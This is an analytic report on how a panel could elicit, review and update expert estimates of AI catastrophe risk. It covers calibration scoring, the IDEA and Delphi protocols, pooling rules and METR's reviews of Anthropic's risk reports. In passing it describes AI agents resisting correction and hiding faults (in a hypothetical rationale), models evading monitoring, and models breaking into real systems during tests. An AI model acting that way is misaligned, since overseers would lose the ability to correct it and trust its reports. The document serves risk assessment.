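Suppose an expert gives a 5 per cent chance to each of a series of independent events, and none of them happens. If the estimates were right, the chance of no event in *n* trials would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 5.1 per cent after 58 trials and 4.8 per cent after 59. It therefore takes 59 trials without an event to reject the expert's figure as too high at the 5 per cent level. Rejecting an estimate of 1 per cent takes 299 such trials, and rejecting 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

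A forecast of whether a catastrophe will happen by 2040 can be tested only once. Suppose a regulator thinks an expert who says 5 per cent and an expert who says 0.1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by 2040, the regulator should raise the probability that the second expert is right from 50 per cent to about 51. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the first expert by 50 to 1, but it would come too late to be useful.

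The panel could assemble 59 smaller events to which an expert gives 5 per cent each. The calculation then requires the events to be independent, which is unlikely in AI because faster progress affects almost all of them at once. For example, if the four AI results in the tournament were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. If a single surprise about the pace of AI lay behind them, the chance could be as high as 2.3 per cent, the lowest of the four figures.

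*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when calibration questions share a common cause, one surprise can push many answers into the same band, so that a perfectly calibrated expert can score very badly. In Calleo's simulations, a test using Cooke's standard score rejected up to 68 per cent of calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 per cent. In three real social science studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

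The simplest correction is to put the equivalent number of independent questions into Cooke's formula. If Anna's 20 questions were worth only 12 independent ones, her score would be about 0.06 instead of 0.006, which is too high for anyone to be very confident that she was badly calibrated. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in the underlying model, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

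Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Questions that an AI panel could use

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification with experts*, recommend calibration questions that are representative of the real questions and in exactly the same format, because there's no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another. They also admit that little is known about what makes a good calibration question. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) adds that questions about the future are better than questions about the past. For AI, questions about the future are almost a necessity,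 because the experts have probably read about most past results.

Cooke's method doesn't suit a question like "Will AI kill a million people by 2040?", because his experts give quantiles for a quantity and the answer here is a single probability. Asking for a 90 per cent range around that probability doesn't help, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither result could show whether the range was right. A panel therefore needs calibration questions about both quantities and yes-or-no events. It can use Cooke's score for the quantities. For the events it could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

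These are some possible questions:

| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | What is the highest score that any publicly available model will reach on a named set of hacking exercises within six months? | Quantiles |
| Benchmarks | What will be the lowest cost, a year from now, of reaching today's best score on those exercises? | Quantiles |
| Evaluation results | In a laboratory trial now under way, how many more novices will succeed with an AI model's help than without it? | Quantiles |
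| Evaluation results | In an unpublished test, how often did a monitoring system catch a model doing something it had been told not to do? | Quantiles |
| Incidents | What losses from cybercrime will Americans report to the FBI for 2027? | Quantiles |
| Incidents | Will a major developer withdraw a released model for safety reasons within a year? | Probability |
| Regulation | Will the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act by the end of 2028? | Probability |
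| Regulation | Will the United States pass a law by the end of 2028 that lets a regulator block a model's release? | Probability |

Benchmarks give quick, clear answers, but if the best model already scores 97 per cent, every expert will give nearly the same range and the question won't test their calibration. The project team should pick benchmarks on which models still have much room to improve, and shouldn't let benchmarks dominate the set, because their results are the most likely to share a common cause. Legal and political questions depend less on the pace of AI progress, and they test whether the experts understand how governments behave.

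Unpublished evaluation results are especially useful because answers about them can be scored immediately. Developers' staff, who would already be resource experts, could give the results to the project team under seal before the panel answers. The team would have to check that no panel member already knew them, and it should choose the tests itself so that a company can't supply only flattering results.

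Even a well-chosen set of calibration questions would cover the subject unevenly. A simple chain of events might run from a dangerous capability, to loss of control, to a million deaths. Assessors could ask dozens of questions about capability and some about control, such as the one on monitoring. They could ask almost nothing about whether society would contain the damage once control was lost, apart from how institutions respond to much smaller incidents.

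Work on AI risk has made little progress on any of this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes preparing experts with simple calibration exercises, much as the NRC staff recommend. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list calibration against known outcomes as an unresolved problem. They point out that ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability, doesn't yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

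The number of questions also has to be practical. Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, and the panel also needs time for the questions about catastrophe. A standing pool of experts could answer six calibration questions every three months, much as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. After two years each expert would have answered 48, though dependence between the questions might make them worth only about 20 independent ones. New members would have no record, and the panel shouldn't give them an average score as if they did.

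### How a regulator could use the scores

A good score on questions like these would justify largely trusting an expert's ranges for similar quantities over similar periods. If an expert has accurately predicted how often monitoring systems catch misbehaving models, a regulator has a reason to give that person's next estimate of a detection rate more weight. The case for performance weights is strongest for component quantities like these because the panel can keep checking them.

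A poor score after 20 or more questions, corrected for dependence, is also useful. The project team can show the expert the results, give more training and ask for wider ranges. If that doesn't help, the team could leave the expert's numbers out of the weighted estimates for those components but still publish them. Leaving them out after only ten questions would be unwise, because luck has so much influence on the score.

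None of this would justify preferring one expert's 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe to another's 5 per cent. The tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, and there is no prospect of enough independent trials to test the estimates directly. The panel should therefore weight the experts equally when combining their estimates of the overall probability, and publish each expert's calibration record beside their estimate. It could also publish the result that performance weights would have given. If those weights would have moved the combined figure from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, readers ought to know that, even though the scores don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

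The panel should not describe its estimate of the probability of catastrophe as "calibrated", since only its answers to other questions have been tested. An expert with an excellent record on those questions could have overlooked an obvious route to disaster that an expert with a poor record found. The other experts can discover the oversight only by examining the reasons behind each estimate.

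## How are the judgements drawn out, explained and combined?

To examine one another's reasons, panel members have to see the same evidence, hear each other's arguments and have time to question them. The project team can organise this in several ways, and its choice could change the panel's numbers.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose six experts are estimating the chance that AI will cause at least 1 million deaths by the end of 2040, assuming the law doesn't change. They start with a shared evidence file. The NRC staff want such a file to cover the most important and most recent data, be useful to every speciality on the panel and be easy to search. Each item should come with its source, the conditions in which it was collected and its known weaknesses. For AI, the file might hold incident records, safety test results, and the best papers arguing that people will or won't keep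 control of advanced systems.

Compiling the file takes longer than people expect. For an NRC project on mistakes by reactor crews, four data specialists started several months before the first workshop, but the experts received the file only about two weeks before it, too late to review it thoroughly.

Before opening the file, the experts have a training session on bias. Anchoring, the habit of starting from one figure and adjusting it too little, is a particular danger with AI because most of the panel will already have seen published estimates of the chance of extinction. The NRC staff think anchoring is unavoidable when data are scarce, but the team can at least ask the experts to write down which figure or past event they start from, so that others can question the choice.

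Some experts will not want to give a number. In an NRC project on fire damage to electrical cables, several panel members said they had no basis for one, even when they had opinions about what would happen. Most became more comfortable with the process, but the panel still avoided estimating many cases with little data by grouping or excluding them. The NRC staff quote a recommendation that future training spend more time on such doubts. With AI the doubts may be justified, so the team should record a refusal and the reasons for it instead of pressing the expert to invent a figure.

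After a first workshop on the evidence alone, the experts each write down an estimate and their reasons without seeing anyone else's, so that a famous panel member doesn't set everyone's starting point. In the second workshop, the leader shows how to get from evidence to a number in the required form, then questions every expert in the same way. Much of the questioning is about hidden assumptions. An expert who says 10 per cent may be assuming that criminals will steal the most capable models, while one who says 1 per cent assumes that developers will keep them secure. If they agree about everything else, the panel can concentrate on theft. The NRC staff also advise having experts defend views other than their own.

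Finally, the experts revise their estimates in private and explain any change. The project team compiles the results and sends them back to the experts to check for copying errors.

### Three protocols

Several published protocols arrange these stages differently. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five of them for use in health care. Three are especially relevant to AI: the Sheffield framework, the Delphi method and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

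| | Sheffield | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private, with a facilitator | Private | Private |
| Contact between experts | Open discussion, preferably face to face | Only written summaries of the last round | Discussion of anonymous estimates |
| Final estimates | One distribution that the group agrees on | Private, after two or more rounds | Private, after the discussion |
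| Who combines them | The experts | The analysts, in EFSA's version | The analysts |
| Main weakness | Group pressure; the agreed range may be too narrow | Experts can't question one another directly | Little guidance on fitting and combining distributions |

In the Sheffield framework, if the experts still disagree after the discussion, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views, so the experts don't have to share a belief. The resulting description resembles the NRC's community distribution, but the experts have to negotiate it themselves, and a poor facilitator could let the most confident person decide.

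Delphi avoids that problem and can handle many more people. In its classic form, the rounds continue until the answers converge, but researchers have no agreed definition of convergence and have used thresholds from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. EFSA's version fixes the number of rounds and averages the final estimates.

Soares and colleagues suggest that the Sheffield framework may suit subjects with little evidence, where experts can learn from one another. They also warn against consensus methods when the aim is to find out how uncertain people are. Both pieces of advice apply to AI catastrophe, because there is little evidence about it and a great deal of disagreement. IDEA seems the best compromise because it lets experts learn from the discussion without having to agree.

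There isn't much evidence that one elicitation protocol gives better answers than another. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found that they fully agreed on only a few points, including piloting the exercise, using five to ten experts, collecting written reasons and combining the judgements only after the elicitation. Hardly any experiments supported the other choices. A regulator would therefore have trouble rejecting an AI assessment for using Delphi instead of IDEA, but could fairly object if the team had chosen no protocol in advance.

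### IDEA's four-step question

IDEA asks for four numbers about each uncertain quantity. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 forbidden actions by an AI model a monitoring system will catch. An expert might answer:

1. Lowest plausible value: 400
2. Highest plausible value: 950
3. Best guess: 800
4. Confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest: 70 per cent

The usual alternative is to ask the expert straight away for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value. Bojke and colleagues report a suggestion that this makes people focus on the first few possibilities that come to mind, and that it is better to ask for the lower bound, the upper bound and the middle separately. IDEA also lets the experts choose their own level of confidence.

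The analysts must then make the ranges comparable, since one expert may be 70 per cent sure of their range and another 95 per cent sure. A simple method is to stretch each side of the range in proportion. To convert a 70 per cent range to a 90 per cent range, the analysts multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which turns 400 to 950 into roughly 286 to 993. This can produce impossible values, such as more than 1,000 catches out of 1,000, so it is often better to fit a probability distribution with suitable limits.

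Like Cooke's three quantiles, the four steps don't suit a question about a single event, such as a catastrophe by 2040. The panel can keep the useful part of the procedure by asking each expert for the strongest argument for a low probability, then the strongest argument for a high one, and then their own figure.

### Nine experts and one kind of cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how much language models help criminals attack computer systems. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the project. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts and asked the nine who took part about one scenario, in which a criminal group extorts money from small businesses.

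The underlying model multiplies together the number of such groups, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Success depends on several steps, so there were ten factors in all. The experts received an estimate of each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in a published set of security exercises. Each expert gave about 50 estimates, all with ranges and reasons. The experts worked in their own time and met once online between the two rounds, with superforecasters leading the discussion. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

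The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. When the researchers combined the estimates into expected yearly losses, a small share of very high values raised the mean above at least three quarters of the values in the distribution.

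Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 across experts, ranging from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, since a confident dissenter may be right. Other answers looked more like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI estimate, and another gave the same answer for all five capability levels. A leader who reads the answers as they arrive could ask about such cases before the workshop.

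The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, partly because AI models stood in for the experts in the other eight scenarios. A more serious limitation for assessing catastrophe is that the ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, not the chance of an extreme event. The researchers expect this to understate risks in which rare disasters cause much of the harm, and would model those separately. Their study shows that busy specialists will estimate dozens of components of an AI risk, but it provides much less support for asking them about an event that kills a million people.

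### What a written rationale should contain

A rationale is the written evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind an expert's number. The NRC staff want it to include any important calculations and the main sources of uncertainty. A rationale for an estimate of AI catastrophe should have at least the five parts in this table, which are filled in for a hypothetical expert's estimate of 2 per cent.

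| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence used | Tests of how often monitoring systems catch disobedient models; death rates in long power cuts |
| Causal path | Operators hand power grids over to AI agents, the agents resist correction, and blackouts last for months. This accounts for 1.2 percentage points, and all other routes for 0.8 |
| Assumptions | No new laws; half of grid operators keep manual controls |
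| Strongest counter-evidence | Engineers have restored power within days after most large failures |
| What would change the number | Down to 1% if every operator kept manual controls; up to 5% if an agent in real use hid a serious fault for a month |

A reviewer can test a rationale by attaching it to a different number. If the text would support 0.2 or 20 per cent equally well, it doesn't explain why the expert chose 2 per cent. The last row helps most here, because the expert must say how much a particular piece of news would change the estimate. The panel can also use it to decide what to watch for after the assessment is finished.

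The rationale should also include the expert's first estimate and the reason for any revision. One expert might move from 10 to 6 per cent after learning that an alarming test had used an outdated safeguard. Another might make the same change only because the other experts gave lower estimates. That can also be sensible, since other people's opinions are evidence, but it makes the final estimates less independent than they look, so an analyst who averages them counts some opinions twice.

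SaferAI tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. Its researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, who could draw on knowledge of many past attacks. A reviewer of the rationale in the table would have no past AI catastrophes to compare it with.

Writing a full rationale for every probability would exhaust the panel. One rationale can cover several related questions if the expert explains the differences between the answers, such as why an event is three times as likely by 2060 as by 2040.

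### Named or anonymous

Anonymity is most useful for the first estimates, because a junior researcher can more easily disagree with a senior one if nobody knows who gave which figure. Anonymity is harder to maintain in the workshop, where people have to defend their figures, and hardly possible in a panel of six whose members have all published on the subject.

Whether to publish the experts' names is a separate decision. The NRC staff prefer named experts, whereas the EPA labelled its experts' results with letters in its 2006 analysis of air pollution. Letters protect experts from angry employers, funders and strangers, which is a concern in AI, and let them change position without embarrassment. But readers of an AI assessment will want to know whether experts with industry grants gave lower estimates than those with philanthropic funding, and letters alone would hide this.

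On balance, an AI panel should keep the first round anonymous and publish the final estimates under the experts' names. If naming them drives away too many good candidates, the panel could identify each expert by a letter instead and state their field and main source of funding. This would fall short of what the NRC staff recommend, and many readers would guess the names in a small panel.

### Four experts and one number

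Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a stated rule. Suppose four experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The table shows the combined probability under three common rules, and how it changes if one expert drops out.

| Rule | All four | Without the 50% | Without the 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | 3.7% | 20.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 1% | 10% |
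| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The third rule works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The four experts' odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives about 0.0326, which is a probability of 0.0326 / 1.0326, or 3.2 per cent.

If a law applied to any risk above 5 per cent, the choice between these rules would determine whether the law applied here. The project team must therefore choose one before seeing any estimates.

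The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. It suits decisions that depend on expected harm, because a one-in-four chance that the most worried expert is right should count for a lot. But that expert alone contributes 12.5 of the 15.3 percentage points, so an expert who wanted to raise the result could do so by exaggerating.

The median largely prevents that. If the most worried expert went from 50 to 99 per cent, the mean would rise by 12 points and the median would not move. For the same reason, the median may not reflect a well-founded warning. It is also somewhat arbitrary when the number of experts is even, since 5.5 per cent is only the midpoint of the wide gap between 1 and 10.

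Under the geometric mean of odds, a step from 0.1 to 1 per cent matters about as much as a step from 1 to 10. This rule also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, giving a probability of 6.1 per cent. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, pooling the new estimates gives 21.8 per cent, but doubling the old pooled odds gives 26.5.

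However, very low estimates strongly influence this rule. If the least worried expert said 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.1, the result would fall from 3.2 to 0.6 per cent, though few people can tell such small probabilities apart. The rule can also give estimates for components that don't add up to the total the experts agreed on. Two experts might both put the total risk at 10 per cent, made up of two routes that can't both happen, but one gives the routes 1 and 9 per cent and the other gives them 9 and 1. The geometric mean of odds is 3.1 per cent for each route, which adds up to 6.1 per cent after rounding. The arithmetic mean is 5 per cent for each route, which adds up to 10.

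A panel could also publish no pooled number, since none of the four experts believes the pooled figures of 15.3, 5.5 or 3.2 per cent. The NRC staff allow this when judgements differ so widely that it is hard to find one representative figure. In that case, they want the elicitation to report each significantly different view, so that analysts can use them separately. But a regulator comparing costs and benefits may need one number, and journalists will calculate an average if the panel doesn't.

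Pooling loses less information when the experts estimate quantities. SaferAI's researchers picked one expert at random, ran the whole model with values drawn from that expert's ranges, and repeated this many times. The resulting distribution is wide if the experts disagree. Because each run uses only one expert's values, one person's view of the attackers is never combined with another's view of the damage. When each expert gives a single probability for one event, the same procedure produces only the mean of those probabilities.

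An AI panel should publish the individual estimates first and most prominently. If the regulator needs a pooled figure, the mean with equal weights is the best choice, because it fits calculations of expected harm and adds up across components. The panel should publish the other two results beside it, along with the mean without the highest estimate, so that readers can see that one person's estimate raises the mean from 3.7 to 15.3 per cent.

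### Twelve experts on fine particles

The EPA has published separate estimates in this way. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences recommended that the agency better describe the uncertainty in its benefit estimates, using expert judgement as well as data. The EPA and the White House budget office first ran a pilot elicitation, asking experts how many early deaths fine particles in the air cause. They had to finish it within a year, so they held no workshops and took experts from two existing Academy panels.

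The full study had twelve experts and included workshops before and after the elicitation. The experts judged whether particles cause the deaths, whether there is a level below which they do no harm, and how steeply deaths rise with exposure.

The EPA used the answers in its 2006 regulatory analysis of new air quality standards. For each expert, it calculated a distribution for the number of early deaths that the standards would prevent in 2020. It then showed the twelve distributions, labelled A to L, side by side with two it had derived from epidemiological studies. The central estimates ranged from 1,200 to 12,700 deaths. Following the Academy's advice, the agency marked which results came from experts and which from data. Later analyses considered whether the experts' results should replace the main estimate, which came from a large study of the American population.

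This is a good precedent for showing disagreement in an official document. The EPA's task was easier, though, because even the lowest of its central estimates meant more than a thousand lives saved, and readers could compare the experts' estimates with two sets of real data. An AI regulator would have no such data, and a risk of 0.1 per cent could justify a very different policy from a risk of 50 per cent.

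## Who reviews the assessment, and how often is it updated?

Readers of an AI assessment would depend heavily on independent reviewers, because there would be no real data to check the experts' figures against and some of the evidence would be secret. The estimate would also go out of date much faster than one about air pollution.

### What reviewers check, and when

SSHAC's original 1997 guidelines distinguished technical review from process review. A technical reviewer asks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In May 2026, for example, METR reviewed the AI developer Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument rested partly on a survey about how people inside the company used a model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had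 counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate.

A process reviewer checks whether the project team followed its procedure, such as whether the experts wrote down their first estimates before seeing anyone else's and whether the team chose the pooling rule in advance. An assessment of AI catastrophe needs both technical and process review, but process review matters more than usual because nobody can check the final number. A technical reviewer whose own estimate is 0.1 per cent can't reject the panel's 5 per cent just because the two differ. The reviewer has to point to evidence the panel overlooked or flaws in its reasoning.

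Late review, which starts when the report is finished, costs little and brings in people with no attachment to the work, but by then it is often too late to correct the problems they find. If a late reviewer discovers that two experts misunderstood a question, the team can only discard their answers or bring the panel back. Participatory peer review runs through the whole project, so the team can reword the question before anyone answers it.

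Nuclear guidance moved towards participatory review for this reason. In 1996, the NRC's advice for the waste programme still treated review as separate from elicitation. Under the current SSHAC guidelines by Ake and colleagues, the team briefs the review panel after the preliminary hazard calculations and before the final ones. Even in the smallest studies, reviewers ask questions at set points. In larger studies, they usually watch the workshops without joining in, send written comments, and state in a final letter whether the team has dealt with their comments.

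### How reviewers lose their independence

Someone who has spent a year helping to improve a study may find it hard to condemn the result. Reviewers can also come to depend on the people they review. METR admits this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It needed good relations with the companies, and this affected the process, how hard it resisted redactions and which claims it left out. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for such work, but companies give it free access to their models, and a reviewer who offends a company may not get that access again.

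An AI assessment could reduce the problem by letting reviewers identify faults but not draft the corrections, and by publishing their comments with the team's replies. METR did something similar in May, when it published both its original review and an updated one because Anthropic planned to revise its report after the review. The regulator could also appoint one or two late reviewers who had no part in the earlier work. They would catch less than the participatory reviewers but have no reason to protect the study.

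Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of one section. Claude is the company's own AI model, so although it may well catch mistakes, a regulator could not count its review as independent.

The EPA task force advises that experts should not review the result of an elicitation that used their judgements. This is easy to follow in a large field, but harder in a small one like AI catastrophe risk. Suppose a standing pool of 40 includes five biosecurity specialists. One is on the panel, one works with that person and another has the same main funder, which leaves two possible reviewers. Organisations have conflicts too. METR's tests would probably be in the panel's evidence file, so METR should not judge how well the panel used them.

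Process reviewers don't need to know much about AI, so the regulator could recruit people who have run elicitations on earthquakes or food safety. Technical reviewers could each take one component, which would make qualified people easier to find. People who declined to join the panel because they saw no basis for an estimate would also make good reviewers. They know the field, gave no estimate themselves and are likely to be hard to satisfy.

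### Confidential evidence and METR's reviews

Anthropic published a redacted version of its August report and showed METR a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the part about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal report alone and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

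The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, but the public still can't see the examples.

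Anthropic soon began giving a METR team much better access, similar to an employee's, and announced this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argued that some safety evidence would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine it and publish their conclusions. The access led to two publications on 5 November about AI's role in speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

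METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public therefore got better-informed conclusions than in October, but had less chance to check them.

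*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public can miss. According to Anthropic's public report, AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speedup above 2x plausible. The two versions are consistent, but the private one is much less certain.

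Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. An accountant can audit secret books because accountants agree on the rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two competent reviewers could therefore see the same secret file and reach different conclusions. This is a strong reason to publish as much evidence as possible. Confidential review is still useful for confirming facts, such as how often a monitoring system failed.

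### What access a reviewer would need

METR's experience suggests that reviewers of an AI catastrophe assessment would need the following:

| Access | Reason |
|---|---|
| All the evidence the panel had, before the first workshop | Reviewers can't tell whether experts overlooked evidence that they haven't seen themselves |
| Companies' internal reports as well as the public versions | To check whether the public version is more reassuring |
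| Raw records that the reviewers choose | A company's selection may leave out the worst cases |
| Staff who can answer questions | Written reports rarely explain how a test could have gone wrong |
| Each expert's first estimate, revisions and reasons | To look for group pressure and copied reasoning |
| The right to publish conclusions and describe what is missing | A company should not be able to veto criticism |

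Asking for raw records may be useful even before the reviewers read them. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems during a security test, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

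Some companies will object that every extra reviewer increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An AI panel could adopt similar rules, but it would need at least two reviewers with full access so that readers don't have to depend on one person's account.

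The panel can also show how much the confidential evidence mattered. Each expert could give one estimate based on public evidence and another after reading the confidential file. If the median rises from 2 to 4 per cent, readers learn that the confidential evidence was worrying without seeing it. A company might object to publishing this too, but the figure reveals very little about how its models work.

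### When a hazard study needs replacing

Ake and colleagues set no fixed lifetime for an earthquake study. They treat whether an existing study is still adequate and what to do if it isn't as separate questions. A new study can replace the old one, a revision can change the parts that new data or models affect, or a refinement can add detail, usually to adapt a regional study to one site.

The same three options would work for AI. A panel should replace its assessment if the laws it assumed have changed or its questions no longer cover the main dangers. It could revise one component after new tests of monitoring systems. A regulator deciding about a particular model might need only a refinement of the existing assessment.

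But having no timetable for updates suits earthquakes better than AI. New research changes what geologists know about a fault, though the fault itself hardly changes in a human lifetime. The danger from AI can change between one year's models and the next, even if nobody publishes anything that clearly contradicts the old assessment.

### Fixed intervals or triggers

With yearly updates, the average delay before the panel considers important news is six months, if the news arrives at a random time. Triggers, which are events that require the panel to reconsider its estimate, can shorten the delay, but they cover only changes that somebody anticipated. Fixed dates also let the panel account for gradual change, and they make it harder for a government to reopen the assessment only when it dislikes the answer.

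A serious incident is the most obvious trigger for an update, but people may not discover it for a long time. The fourth incident in Anthropic's records happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes a gap in the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months and later changed an earlier risk rating. The discovery of an incident, however old, should therefore trigger an update, and the panel should check whether the incident also affects earlier estimates. The panel should wait a few weeks before giving a new overall probability, because early reports are often wrong and people may overreact to a recent accident.

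Capability thresholds give earlier warning, but people can dispute the measurements. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied research was going 1.97 times as fast. If the trigger is a factor of 2, that result falls just short, but no one can measure the speed of research that precisely. It would be safer to reopen the assessment whenever the threshold lies within the plausible range of the measurement. The outside reviewers should decide this, since a company has an interest in the answer.

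A failed set of calibration questions could be a trigger too, but frequent testing produces false alarms. Suppose the team tests six perfectly calibrated experts every three months, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing an expert. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. One test a year on each expert's full record, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, reduces this to at most 6 per cent. Even then, the team should check what the expert got wrong before recalling the whole panel. An underestimate of the pace of AI shared by most of the panel matters more than one expert's poor results in a single year.

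### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Among the experts were 97 people from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 from industry.

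*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's surveys as monthly, but they have been slightly less frequent. Wave 2 opened on 18 August 2025 and Wave 9 on 19 May 2026, an average of 39 days per wave. Most waves cover a new subject, such as science, robotics or the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. So although the surveys are frequent, for much of LEAP's first year they produced little direct evidence of how respondents' forecasts were changing.

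Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's results provides a useful baseline for catastrophe risk. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. The median expert also attributed to AI roughly 30 per cent of all risk of a catastrophe on that scale this century in the slow scenario, and about two thirds in the rapid one.

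Some of the shorter forecasts are hard to score. For 2026, the median expert predicted reported cybercrime losses of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI should publish its figure in 2027, but the scenarios describe progress up to 2030. Unless the losses are far from both predictions, nobody will know which forecast to score until 2030.

The survey also shows how quickly news can make an answer outdated. It closed on 10 June, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Both models were already out, so this did not count as restricting a model's initial release, which was what LEAP had asked about. But some forecasters would probably have answered differently if the survey had closed a week later.

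LEAP's size lets the institute compare large groups and test different wordings on randomly chosen members. But it is a survey, not an elicitation, so an AI panel could best use it to supply calibration questions and to check whether six experts' views differ markedly from the field's.

### Telling a real change from a false one

Suppose a panel of six replaces two members between 2027 and 2028. The table shows all the members' estimates, in per cent, for the same question in each year.

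| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Four members who stay | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Two members who leave | 1, 8 | 2, 7 |
| Two members who join | | 3, 15 |
| Mean of the current panel | 3 | 5 |
| Mean of the original six | 3 | 3.5 |

The published mean rises by 2 percentage points, but only 0.5 points of the rise come from people changing their minds, and the rest comes from the new members. They may be better judges than the people they replaced, so 5 per cent could still be the better estimate. But it would be wrong to announce that the experts had become much more worried. LEAP has a similar problem if different people answer each wave, and the simplest check is to compare only the answers of people who took part in both waves.

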